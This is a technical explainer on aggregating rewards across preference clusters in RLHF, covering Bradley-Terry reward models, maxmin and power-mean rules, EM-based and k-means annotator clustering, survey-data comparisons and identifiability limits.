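# Aggregating rewards over preference clusters discovered from annotator data

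## Background: preference data, reward models and the worst-off rule

Reward aggregation over preference clusters is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that trains language models on the judgements of people who disagree with each other. Developers usually fit one scoring function to everyone's judgements and train the model to score well on it. Under the cluster approach, they group the judges by their choices, fit a separate scoring function to each group, and train one model to make the lowest group score as high as possible. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) combined these steps into one procedure, and later work such as *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds on it.

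### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference data consists of comparisons in which an annotator (a person, or in many experiments a language model playing a person) reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Each record holds the prompt $x$, the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the choice, and sometimes an identifier for the annotator. The identifier matters a great deal for clustering because nothing else links one person's choices to each other, but many datasets lack it. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that large datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per person to estimate anyone's preferences separately. A well-documented exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people in 75 countries rated responses in 8,011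 conversations with 21 language models. Every rating carries a pseudonymous identifier and links to the rater's survey profile.

To turn choices into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that an annotator picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is a logistic function of the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

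When two responses have a reward gap of 0, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, and the reward scale has no fixed zero point.

A reward model is a function that learns such scores from data. Typically it is a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Developers fit it by minimising

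$$L(r) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose, $y^-$ is the one the annotator turned down, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the chosen response has a clearly higher score. Once fitted, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has ever read, and the next stage relies on this.

The language model in training is the policy, $\pi$, which one can treat as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Developers adjust it to maximise

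$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be $\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A reward advantage of 1 over another response therefore multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 55 when $\beta$ is 0.25. For this reason, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can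 become large in the trained policy.

### What a pooled reward model learns

Suppose the annotators fall into groups with different tastes, and a developer fits a single reward model to all the comparisons together. Write $p_u$ for the probability that a member of group $u$ picks $y_1$, and $\eta_u$ for that group's share of the records. Across the whole file, $y_1$ wins with probability

$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta_u\, p_u$$

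The expected loss on this pair is $-\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the reward model predicts. This loss is smallest at $q = \bar p$, so training pushes the pooled reward model toward the share-weighted average of the groups' choice probabilities, as Chakraborty and colleagues prove. The averaging rule follows from the loss function without anyone having to choose it. The weights are shares of feedback, so an annotator who labels ten times as many pairs as another gets ten times the weight.

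Averaging probabilities can rank two responses differently from averaging rewards. Suppose 60% of the records come from people who pick response A over response B 90% of the time, and 40% come from people who pick A only 1% of the time. The pooled probability of picking A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.544, so the pooled reward model ranks A higher. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the larger group's reward gap is 2.2 in favour of A and the smaller group's is 4.6 in favour of B, so their weighted average favours B by about 0.5. The rankings differ because the logistic curve flattens at its ends, so a very strong preference moves the pooled probability hardly more than a strong one. Echenique and colleagues state the general result that, even with unlimited data, the pooled fit does not converge to the population's average utility.

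In some cases, no reward can reproduce the pooled average. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses, in which pooled preferences favor the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first, each by two to one. A single reward would have to score each response above the next in this cycle, which is impossible, so the fitted reward is a compromise. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set freely for each response, the compromise ranks responses by their Borda score, the probability that a response beats an alternative drawn at random.

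Chakraborty and colleagues measured the effect on a minority in an early test that used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers fitted one reward model to mixtures of the two groups and checked how often it predicted each group's choices.

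| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the ratio reaches 2:1. From that ratio on, the reward model's accuracy for the minority is below 50%, because it has learned the majority's preferences and applies them to both groups. The majority's accuracy improves only a little. The last column weights the two groups equally. Weighted by their ratio, accuracy is 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1, so a developer who tested the reward model only on data with the same mix as the training data would not notice the minority's low accuracy.

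The users in the table are simulated and their instructions were written to clash, so the table is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size among real people. In a smaller experiment, the same researchers examined the effect on the trained policy. They built a preference set where 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, and trained GPT-2 on the pooled reward. The model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

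Their theoretical result is a lower bound on what a group loses when the policy is trained on the pooled reward instead of for that group alone. This loss, called the alignment gap, is the difference between the two policies' scores under the group's own reward less the penalty. The bound depends on the group's share of the records and on its distinctiveness, meaning how much further its choice probabilities lie from those of some reference group than any other group's do. The more distinctive the group and the smaller its share, the larger the minimum loss. A heavier penalty weakens the bound, since it holds every policy close to the starting model. The published formula somewhat overstates the bound, because the proof bounds a squared distance and its last step leaves the squares off. The quantities involved are below 1, so the squared version is smaller, but it still depends on distinctiveness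 and share in the same direction. The proof also assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, and the bound applies only to a group that is more distinctive than the rest.

### Ways of combining the groups' rewards

Fitting a separate reward model to each group removes the loss's implicit averaging across groups. A developer who wants a single policy must still combine the groups, but now has to do so explicitly. Let $R_k(\pi)$ denote the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under group $k$'s reward model.

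The average rule maximises $\sum_k w_k R_k(\pi)$, where the weights $w_k$ are either the groups' shares or all equal. Its classic defence is a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies to RLHF. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Social welfare must then be the sum of individual utilities, up to a change of scale. The standard objection to the average rule is that small gains to a large group can outweigh heavy losses to a small one.

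The maxmin rule looks only at the group with the lowest reward:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_k R_k(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Under that rule society should maximise the utility of its worst-off individual. They apply it to groups, and this changes its meaning, since a badly served person inside a well-served group gets no protection from it. Group size drops out as well. A group with 3% of the annotators can steer training as strongly as a group with 60%. (A relative of this rule, minimax regret, compares how far each group falls short of its own best policy.)

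Between the two lies the power mean, a family of rules with one adjustable number $p$:

$$M_p(\pi) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, R_k(\pi)^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The weighted power mean with exponent $p$ is the average at $p = 1$. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, which economists call Nash welfare, and as $p$ goes to $-\infty$ it becomes the minimum, as *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) sets out. Lowering $p$ puts more emphasis on the groups with the lowest rewards. Suppose policy A gives two equally weighted groups rewards of 1 and 4, while policy B gives them 2 and 2.5. The average is higher for A (2.5 against 2.25), but the geometric mean is higher for B (2.24 against 2), and so is the minimum (2 against 1). The ranking switches from A to B as $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

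All of this requires positive rewards, a condition that *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) includes in its definition of the family. Below $p = 1$ the formula uses roots, logarithms or reciprocals, which fail or behave badly at zero and for negative numbers. Bradley-Terry rewards can be negative, and because their zero is arbitrary, a constant can be added to make them all positive, but the choice of constant affects the result. If we add 10 to every reward in the example, the geometric mean becomes higher for A, by 12.4 to 12.2, although no choice probability has changed. Rankings by the average or the minimum stay the same when every reward shifts by the same constant.

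One way round the problem is to assume it away, as *Projection Optimization* (2025) does by taking rewards to lie between 0 and a fixed ceiling. Another is the family that Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use, which replaces powers with exponentials:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

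Here $r_i$ is the reward of person $i$ and $N$ is the number of people. The expression is taken to be the plain average at $\alpha = 0$, and it tends to the minimum reward as $\alpha$ goes to $-\infty$. It works with negative rewards, and adding the same constant to everyone's reward doesn't change how it ranks policies.

Social choice theorists have worked out how people's rewards must be comparable for each rule to make sense, and *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates the results. Adding rewards makes sense if different people's gains can be measured in the same units, and taking the minimum makes sense if one can tell who is at a lower level. The other power means require a common scale with a meaningful zero. Bradley-Terry rewards have no meaningful zero, so the rules between the sum and the minimum are the hardest to justify here.

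### Recorded traits and inferred clusters

So far we have taken the groups as given. In practice, a developer can group annotators by recorded traits, such as age, gender or country, or infer groups from their choices. A group inferred from choices is a preference cluster, a set of people who choose alike whatever their background. Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the concern for minorities with race, age and gender, but their algorithm infers groups from choices without using any of these traits.

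The simplest reason to infer groups is that datasets often don't record annotators' traits. Kirk and colleagues list missing annotator identifiers and sociodemographic information among the common gaps in feedback datasets. Inferring groups doesn't require sociodemographic information, but it does require identifiers, which show which choices came from the same annotator.

Another reason is that traits may predict preferences badly. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 8B to predict how each of 2,614 annotators would rate texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Adding an annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input gave better predictions than the text alone. Adding the annotator's identifier instead improved predictions much more, and including the traits as well made no substantial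 difference. Traits gave almost no improvement for annotators absent from the training data. They had helped mainly with annotators whose unusual combination of traits effectively identified them. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) reports no significant association between behavioural clusters of annotators and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country, each tested separately.

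Both studies concern labels on single texts, and people might disagree along different lines when they compare two answers to a question about abortion. The PRISM data show differences by region. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by the ratings of participants in one place at a time, one model fell seven places in Asia and another rose seven in Africa. They also found that random samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings, and that people still disagreed when the prompts were the same. Traits therefore probably carry some information about preferences, but too little to replace preference data.

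Inferred clusters have a cost of their own. People can check whether they belong to a trait group, and can object to how a model treats it. A cluster exists only as the output of a fitting procedure, usually without a name, and its members may have no idea that they are in it. When a developer applies the maxmin rule to clusters, the identity of the protected group depends on that procedure, which runs in five steps:

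1. Collect choices. The developer gathers comparisons, with an identifier for each annotator.
2. Cluster. The developer sorts the annotators into $K$ clusters by how they chose. Somebody has to set $K$, the number of clusters, before or during the fitting.
3. Fit rewards. Each cluster gets its own Bradley-Terry reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues combine this with the clustering, using expectation-maximization (EM), a procedure that alternates between assigning annotators and refitting the reward models.
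4. Aggregate. Under the maxmin rule, the developer computes every cluster's expected reward for the current policy and selects the lowest.
5. Train. An update moves the policy towards higher reward for that cluster, less the penalty for leaving the starting model. The developer then recomputes the cluster rewards, since a different cluster may now be the worst off.

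## How annotators are sorted into clusters

Assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices is circular, because fitting a reward model to each cluster requires knowing which annotators belong to it. EM starts from a guess and alternates between fitting the models and reassigning annotators until the assignments stop changing. A simpler alternative represents each annotator as a point in space, groups nearby points, and fits the models once at the end.

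### Hard assignment

In the version of EM that Chakraborty and colleagues use, each annotator belongs to exactly one cluster. The developer sets $K$ and supplies $K$ pretrained reward models to start from. The assignment step (the E-step) puts annotator $i$ in the cluster

$$k(i) = \arg\max_{k} \prod_{j} P_k(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})$$

where $j$ runs over the annotator's comparisons and $P_k$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under cluster $k$'s reward model. The refitting step (the M-step) trains each reward model on the choices of its current members, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

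Suppose an annotator has made four choices and there are two clusters. The table gives the probability that each current model assigns to each choice the annotator made.

| | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.134 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.042 |

Model 1 has the larger product, so the annotator joins cluster 1. All four choices then count fully towards refitting model 1, including the fourth, which model 2 predicted better. The ratio between the products is only 3.2, but the algorithm would treat the annotator the same way if it were 3,000.

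Because the rule multiplies probabilities, one choice with a very low probability can outweigh several ordinary ones. If model 1 had given the fourth choice a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.4, its product would have been 0.017 and the annotator would have gone to cluster 2. That fourth choice might reflect a real difference in taste or a careless click, but the product is the same either way.

Neither step can make the overall fit worse, provided each refit is at least as good as the model it replaces. Reassigning annotators and refitting models both raise, or leave unchanged, the quantity

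$$\sum_i \max_k \sum_j \log P_k(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})$$

There are only finitely many ways to sort the annotators, so the loop converges. The final sorting may not be the best one, and it depends on the starting models.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether the loop recovers groups built into the data. They used GPT-4 to simulate 60 annotators, 30 in each of two groups, and set $K$ to 2. In one dataset, the groups were the elementary-school and PhD-level groups from the earlier table, and the algorithm had sorted all 60 annotators correctly after the fourth iteration. They report similar results for two more pairs of groups, one split between concise and very informative answers and the other between friendly, witty answers and unfriendly ones.

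The test shows that the algorithm works when the clusters exist and are far apart. Contradictory instructions make the sorting easy. If model 1 gives an annotator's choices a probability of 0.9 each and model 2 gives them 0.1 each, three choices favour cluster 1 by 729 to 1. Within each group, every simulated annotator followed the same instruction, so nobody had mixed tastes. The developer also knew the right $K$. If all 60 annotators had shared one preference, a run with $K=2$ would most likely still have returned two clusters, because small chance differences are enough to split them.

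Group sizes matter most for the maxmin (worst-off) rule, because the small groups it is meant to help contribute little data to fit their own models. Chakraborty and colleagues showed the harm of a pooled reward model with majorities of up to ten to one, but they tested their algorithm's ability to recover the groups on two groups of equal size. Its perfect recovery in that test is little evidence that it would find a minority of 10%.

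### Soft assignment and size weights

It is unclear which cluster an annotator with a ratio of 3.2 belongs to. Soft assignment preserves this uncertainty by giving each annotator a probability of belonging to each cluster. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) does this with a method called EM-DPO, which also estimates the mixture weights, meaning the share of annotators in each cluster.

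EM-DPO doesn't train separate reward models. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons directly. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts two rewards, so a policy $\pi_k$ implies choice probabilities of its own:

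$$P_k(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Each cluster is then a language model, and the probability it assigns to an annotator's choices replaces the reward model used in hard EM. The method also works when annotators choose one response from three or more.

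The E-step applies Bayes' rule. If $\eta_k$ is the current mixture weight of cluster $k$, the probability that annotator $i$ belongs to it is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}$$

The M-step updates the mixture weights and the policies:

$$\eta_k \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma_{ik}, \qquad \pi_k \leftarrow \arg\max_{\pi_k} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log P_k(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})$$

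where $n$ is the number of annotators. The new mixture weight is the average membership probability. The policy update is ordinary DPO in which each of annotator $i$'s comparisons carries the weight $\gamma_{ik}$, and if the clusters have no parameters in common it splits into $K$ separate training runs. Each annotator counts once in the mixture weights, but prolific annotators still carry extra weight in the policy update, as they do in a pooled reward model.

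The algorithm box in the paper leaves $\beta$ out of the choice probabilities, but the derivation in the appendix includes it. The experiments set $\beta$ to 0.1, so leaving it out would make every implied reward gap ten times larger and bring the soft assignments close to hard ones.

Return to the annotator with four choices. With equal mixture weights, the probability of cluster 1 is 0.134 / (0.134 + 0.042) = 0.76, so about three quarters of this person's influence goes to model 1 and a quarter to model 2. Now suppose cluster 1 holds 10% of annotators and cluster 2 holds 90%. The probability of cluster 1 becomes

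$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.134}{0.1 \times 0.134 + 0.9 \times 0.042} = 0.26$$

The annotator's choices are the same and model 1 still predicts them better, but most of the annotator's influence has moved to the larger cluster. For this annotator, that happens when the smaller cluster's share is below about 24%.

A logarithm separates the two influences:

$$\log\frac{\gamma_{i1}}{\gamma_{i2}} = \log\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_2} + \sum_j \log\frac{P_1(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}{P_2(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})}$$

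The size term is fixed, while the evidence term grows with each choice. If the annotator made another four choices with the same probabilities, cluster 1's probability would reach 0.53 despite its 10% share, and after 32 such choices it would exceed 0.99. Size weights therefore pull annotators with short or mixed records into the large cluster.

The pull toward the larger cluster is statistically correct, because if 90% of people belong to one cluster, most people with ambiguous records do too. Chidambaram and colleagues argue that their full EM has better theoretical guarantees than hard clustering, and an example shows one reason. Suppose 100 annotators each choose once between responses A and B. Ninety belong to a majority that picks A 20% of the time, and ten belong to a minority that picks A 80% of the time. Both cluster models and the mixture weights start at these true values. On average,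 26 people pick A, 18 from the majority and 8 from the minority.

Hard assignment without size weights puts all 26 in the small cluster, so more than two thirds of its members come from the majority. And because everyone in the cluster picked A, refitting pushes its probability for A from 0.8 towards 1. The cluster ends up too large, and its preference too strong. Soft assignment gives each person who picked A a 31% probability of belonging to the small cluster and each person who picked B about 3%. Those probabilities add up to ten people's worth of weight, eight of it from people who picked A, so refitting leaves the choice probability at 0.8 and the mixture weight at 0.1. (This shows only that soft EM stays at the truth once there. Finding it from one choice per person is another matter, which the next section takes up.)

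Soft assignment can also make it hard to list a cluster's members. In the example, no annotator has more than a 31% probability of belonging to the minority cluster. If a developer put each annotator in their most likely cluster, all 100 would land in the majority, even though the model correctly estimates the minority's share at 10%.

Neither kind of assignment is neutral for the worst-off rule. The maxmin objective does not depend on cluster size, but size has already affected what the clusters contain. With size weights, minority annotators with short records count mostly towards the majority's model. Without them, the minority's model absorbs people from the majority, and the rule protects an exaggerated version of the minority's taste.

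The E-step formula also assumes that annotators of every type are equally likely to see any given prompt. The derivation needs this assumption to cancel the probability of the prompts, and Chidambaram and colleagues justify it on the grounds that developers assign prompts at random. When people write their own prompts, the topics they ask about carry information about their type that the formula does not use.

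The other condition is that the clusters differ at the start. The algorithm as written begins with $K$ copies of the same reference model and equal mixture weights. Every annotator then has a probability of $1/K$ for each cluster, so all the copies are refitted on identically weighted data and remain identical. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by taking the first assignments from k-means, a simpler clustering method. They name sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation.

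Running a language model for every cluster also takes a lot of memory and computing time. Memory use grows in proportion to $K$, and computing time grows at least as fast, since more clusters may take longer to converge. The experiments used five EM iterations to fine-tune Mistral 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on eight high-end graphics processors.

### Clusters with shared features

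Park and colleagues cut the amount that each cluster has to learn. They write every reward as an inner product

$$r(x,y) = \langle \psi(x,y), \theta \rangle$$

where $\psi$ is a function that turns a prompt and response into a list of $d$ features, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights on those features. All annotators share $\psi$. Their method for clusters has four steps:

1. Fit $\psi$ on everyone's comparisons, along with a separate weight vector for each annotator.
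2. Freeze $\psi$ and look for $K$ cluster vectors $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(K)}$ that maximise $\sum_i \max_k \sum_j \log P_{\theta^{(k)}}(y^+_{ij} \succ y^-_{ij} \mid x_{ij})$.
3. Map each annotator to the cluster whose vector gives their choices the highest likelihood.
4. Train one policy for each cluster.

Step 2 maximises the same objective as hard EM, but searches only over the weight vectors. Park and colleagues adapted the idea of combining the map and the vectors in one problem from federated learning, where many devices train models together without pooling their raw data. They intended the clusters for personalisation, with $K$ deployed models instead of one model that satisfies everyone, but a developer could equally pass the $K$ rewards to a maxmin objective.

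With fixed features, a cluster needs only enough data to estimate $d$ numbers, which should help small clusters. But step 1 may miss a small group's preferences. The theoretical guarantees assume that annotators' true weight vectors are spread over all $d$ directions, with a fair share of annotators supporting each one. Suppose there are ten features, and one of them matters only to 1% of annotators, who care about nothing else. That direction has about a tenth of the support it would have under an even spread. The fitted features may barely capture it, and then no later clustering step can find the group, because every cluster's reward is a combination of the shared features.

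Park and colleagues give a practical version, ClusterDPO, that trains policies directly. It picks $K$ annotators at random and fits one starting policy to each person's choices. In every round it draws $K$ annotators at random, assigns each to the policy that best predicts their choices, and briefly trains each policy on the choices of the drawn annotators assigned to it. After the last round, it assigns everyone once more. When $K=2$ and both drawn annotators are assigned to the same cluster, the other cluster's policy gets no training in that round. Picking the starting annotators at random also makes a small group easy to miss. With a 10% minority and $K=2$, both starting annotators come from the same group 82% of the time.

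Park and colleagues tried two clusters on real comparisons of text summaries, using 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five workers who had labelled the most pairs. Reward models with user clustering predicted held-out choices better than a single reward model, and for Llama 3 8B the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.006). However, we can't tell from five very prolific workers whether a wider population falls into two types.

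### Grouping annotators as points

The methods so far sort annotators by how well a model predicts their choices. Another approach is to represent each annotator as a point in a space and group nearby points, usually with k-means. This algorithm picks $K$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. It resembles hard EM, with distance in place of choice probability.

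Chidambaram and colleagues use a version of this as a baseline. They use RoBERTa-Large, a language model, to turn each response an annotator preferred into a vector (an embedding), then average each annotator's vectors. They split the annotators into two clusters with k-means and train a separate policy on each cluster with DPO.

The clustering takes little compute because it needs no model fitting, but the averages reflect what annotators read as well as what they like. Suppose two people answer a survey question on using the army against drug traffickers, and one chooses "support" and the other "oppose". Their chosen texts may have similar embeddings because they share a topic. Two people with similar politics who answered questions on religion and on trade may lie far apart. The method does not use the rejected responses, which would show what each person turned down. Subtracting the embedding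 of the rejected response from that of the chosen one would remove much of the shared topic, leaving a difference that relates more closely to the choice.

A more refined option is to cluster vectors that already describe preferences. Step 1 of Park and colleagues' method produces one such vector for each annotator, and k-means can group them. According to Park and colleagues, a related 2024 method by Li, Lipton and Leqi learns an embedding for each annotator, and a variant learns one for each cluster.

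Learned vectors avoid the topic problem because $\theta$ gives the weight an annotator puts on each feature whatever the prompt. But each vector has to be estimated from one person's choices. Four choices can favour one of two cluster models over the other, as in the worked example, but they can't determine dozens of separate weights. Noise in the estimates makes the clusters harder to tell apart, and annotators with few choices may end up in almost any cluster.

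Distances between the vectors also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose rewards are built from two features, clarity and humour, and three annotators have weights (0, 0) for Ann, (2, 0) for Ben and (0, 3) for Cem. With $K=2$, k-means groups Ann with Ben and leaves Cem alone. If we halve the numbers that measure clarity and double everyone's weight on it, Ben's weights become (4, 0) and the others stay the same. Every reward and every choice probability is unchanged, but k-means now groups Ann with Cem and leaves Ben alone. Under a maxmin rule, the choice of units therefore determines whether Cem or Ben has his own reward model that the policy must not neglect.

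EM doesn't have this problem, because it uses the weights only to compute choice probabilities. Park and colleagues' theory assumes that the features are unique up to a rotation, which preserves distances, but a trained neural network may not satisfy this assumption. A developer can also avoid the problem by comparing annotators on the reward gaps that their vectors predict for a fixed set of response pairs, since these gaps don't depend on how the features are scaled.

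K-means may also separate annotators who want the same answers because their vectors differ in length. If two annotators rank all responses in the same order but one chooses far more consistently, the Bradley-Terry model gives the consistent annotator a longer vector pointing in the same direction.

### A comparison on survey data

Chidambaram and colleagues compared EM-DPO with k-means on GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They simulated annotators from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). They trained on 1,500 annotators, who each answered 32 questions (48,000 comparisons in total), and tested on another 400. They also had GPT-4 write ten rephrasings of every question, and used different wordings for training and testing.

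A simulated annotator samples an answer according to their country's answer shares, and a random other answer becomes the rejected one. In one question, a Mexican annotator supports using the army against drug traffickers with probability 84%, opposes it with 13%, and refuses to answer or doesn't know with 3%. If the rejected answer is drawn uniformly from the other answers, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the logarithm of each answer's share as its reward. When the pair is "support" and "oppose", the annotator prefers "support" with probability 84 / (84 + 13), or 87%.

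The comparison includes a pooled model, trained with DPO on all the data, and a set of models trained on the true country labels, which Chidambaram and colleagues treat as the best achievable result. They score each method on a country using whichever of its policies does best for that country. The reward margin is the average difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers. Accuracy is the share of pairs where the chosen answer has the higher implied reward. Each cell below gives the margin, then the accuracy.

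| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True country labels | 0.733 / 0.703 | 1.302 / 0.740 | 1.233 / 0.738 | 1.183 / 0.779 |
| EM-DPO | 0.853 / 0.710 | 1.474 / 0.715 | 1.558 / 0.747 | 1.617 / 0.767 |
| k-means | 0.750 / 0.702 | 1.228 / 0.718 | 1.307 / 0.747 | 1.163 / 0.765 |
| Pooled model | 0.613 / 0.681 | 1.139 / 0.732 | 1.187 / 0.754 | 1.187 / 0.754 |

EM-DPO has the largest margin in every country, larger even than the models with true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within the countries that the labels miss. The larger margin could also come from the scale of the implied rewards. Doubling all of a policy's implied rewards doubles its margin without changing any ranking, so a policy that training has pushed further from the reference model can have a larger margin without predicting choices any better.

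The accuracies point towards the less interesting explanation. Averaged over the four countries, accuracy is 0.740 with true labels, 0.735 with EM-DPO, 0.733 with k-means and 0.730 with the pooled model. The pooled model beats EM-DPO in Indonesia and Mexico. EM-DPO's clearest gain is in Britain, the smallest group, where accuracy rises from 0.681 to 0.710. One would expect a pooled model to do worst there, but the table has no error bars, and a three-point gain in one country could be chance.

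Even with perfect knowledge of the countries, average accuracy is only one point higher than the pooled model's, so clustering can do little to improve accuracy on this dataset. Differences between countries affect accuracy only where the countries rank two answers in opposite orders. If 84% of one country and 60% of another support a policy, the same ranking is right for both.

The comparison between the clustering methods is also uneven, because EM-DPO used four clusters and k-means used two. The researchers chose four using validation data from each country. The score takes the best policy for each country, so a method with four policies has more chances to do well than one with two.

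The simulation also favours EM because it draws each annotator's answers independently from their country's national distribution. Nationality is then the only link between one answer and another, which is what the E-step assumes when it multiplies probabilities. Real respondents' answers are linked in other ways. A Mexican voter's view on the army probably predicts their view on policing, so a method that groups people by their choices might well find political camps that cross borders instead of countries.

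Finally, the scores measure the policies, not how accurately annotators were assigned to clusters. Two countries could share the same best policy, or a cluster could mix annotators from all four countries, and the table would not show it. This may not matter much to a developer who wants $K$ specialised models, but it matters under a worst-off rule, because that rule protects clusters, whichever annotators they contain.

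## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about clusters

Two different populations can produce exactly the same preference data, and then no clustering method can tell them apart, however large the dataset. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. For a mixture reward model, these quantities are the $K$ reward models and their mixture weights, regardless of how the clusters are labeled. Whether they are identifiable depends on how many responses an annotator compares at a time, how many choices each annotator makes, and how much the responses vary.

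### Opposite preferences cancel out

Chidambaram and colleagues give a short proof of the simplest failure. Suppose that rewards are weighted sums of features, $\langle \psi(x,y), \theta \rangle$, as in Park and colleagues' method. Half of the annotators have the weights $\theta = b$ and the other half have $\theta = -b$, so whatever one half likes, the other half dislikes equally strongly. Each annotator makes a single choice between two responses. Let $g = \langle b,\, \psi(x,y_1) - \psi(x,y_2) \rangle$ be the reward gap for the first half. The gap for the second half is $-g$, and since $\sigma(-g) = 1 - \sigma(g)$,

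$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \tfrac12\sigma(g) + \tfrac12\sigma(-g) = \tfrac12\sigma(g) + \tfrac12\big(1-\sigma(g)\big) = \tfrac12$$

Every pair splits 50:50, whatever the responses are. People with no preferences would produce the same data. Because $b$ has dropped out of the result, a population divided over gun control would also produce the same data as one divided over the length of answers. A pooled reward model that gives every response the same score fits these data perfectly.

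The two camps don't have to be the same size. If a share $w$ of the annotators has the reversed weights, the pooled probability becomes

$$(1-w)\,\sigma(g) + w\,\sigma(-g) = (1-2w)\,\sigma(g) + 2w\cdot\tfrac12$$

The right-hand side describes a population in which everyone has the weights $b$ but flips a coin for a fraction $2w$ of their answers. So a 10% minority with exactly reversed tastes produces the same two-way data as a uniform population that answers at random a fifth of the time. This holds for every pair, so more responses or more annotators can't distinguish the two populations. A worst-off rule ought to protect the minority if there is one, but two-way data can't show whether there is.

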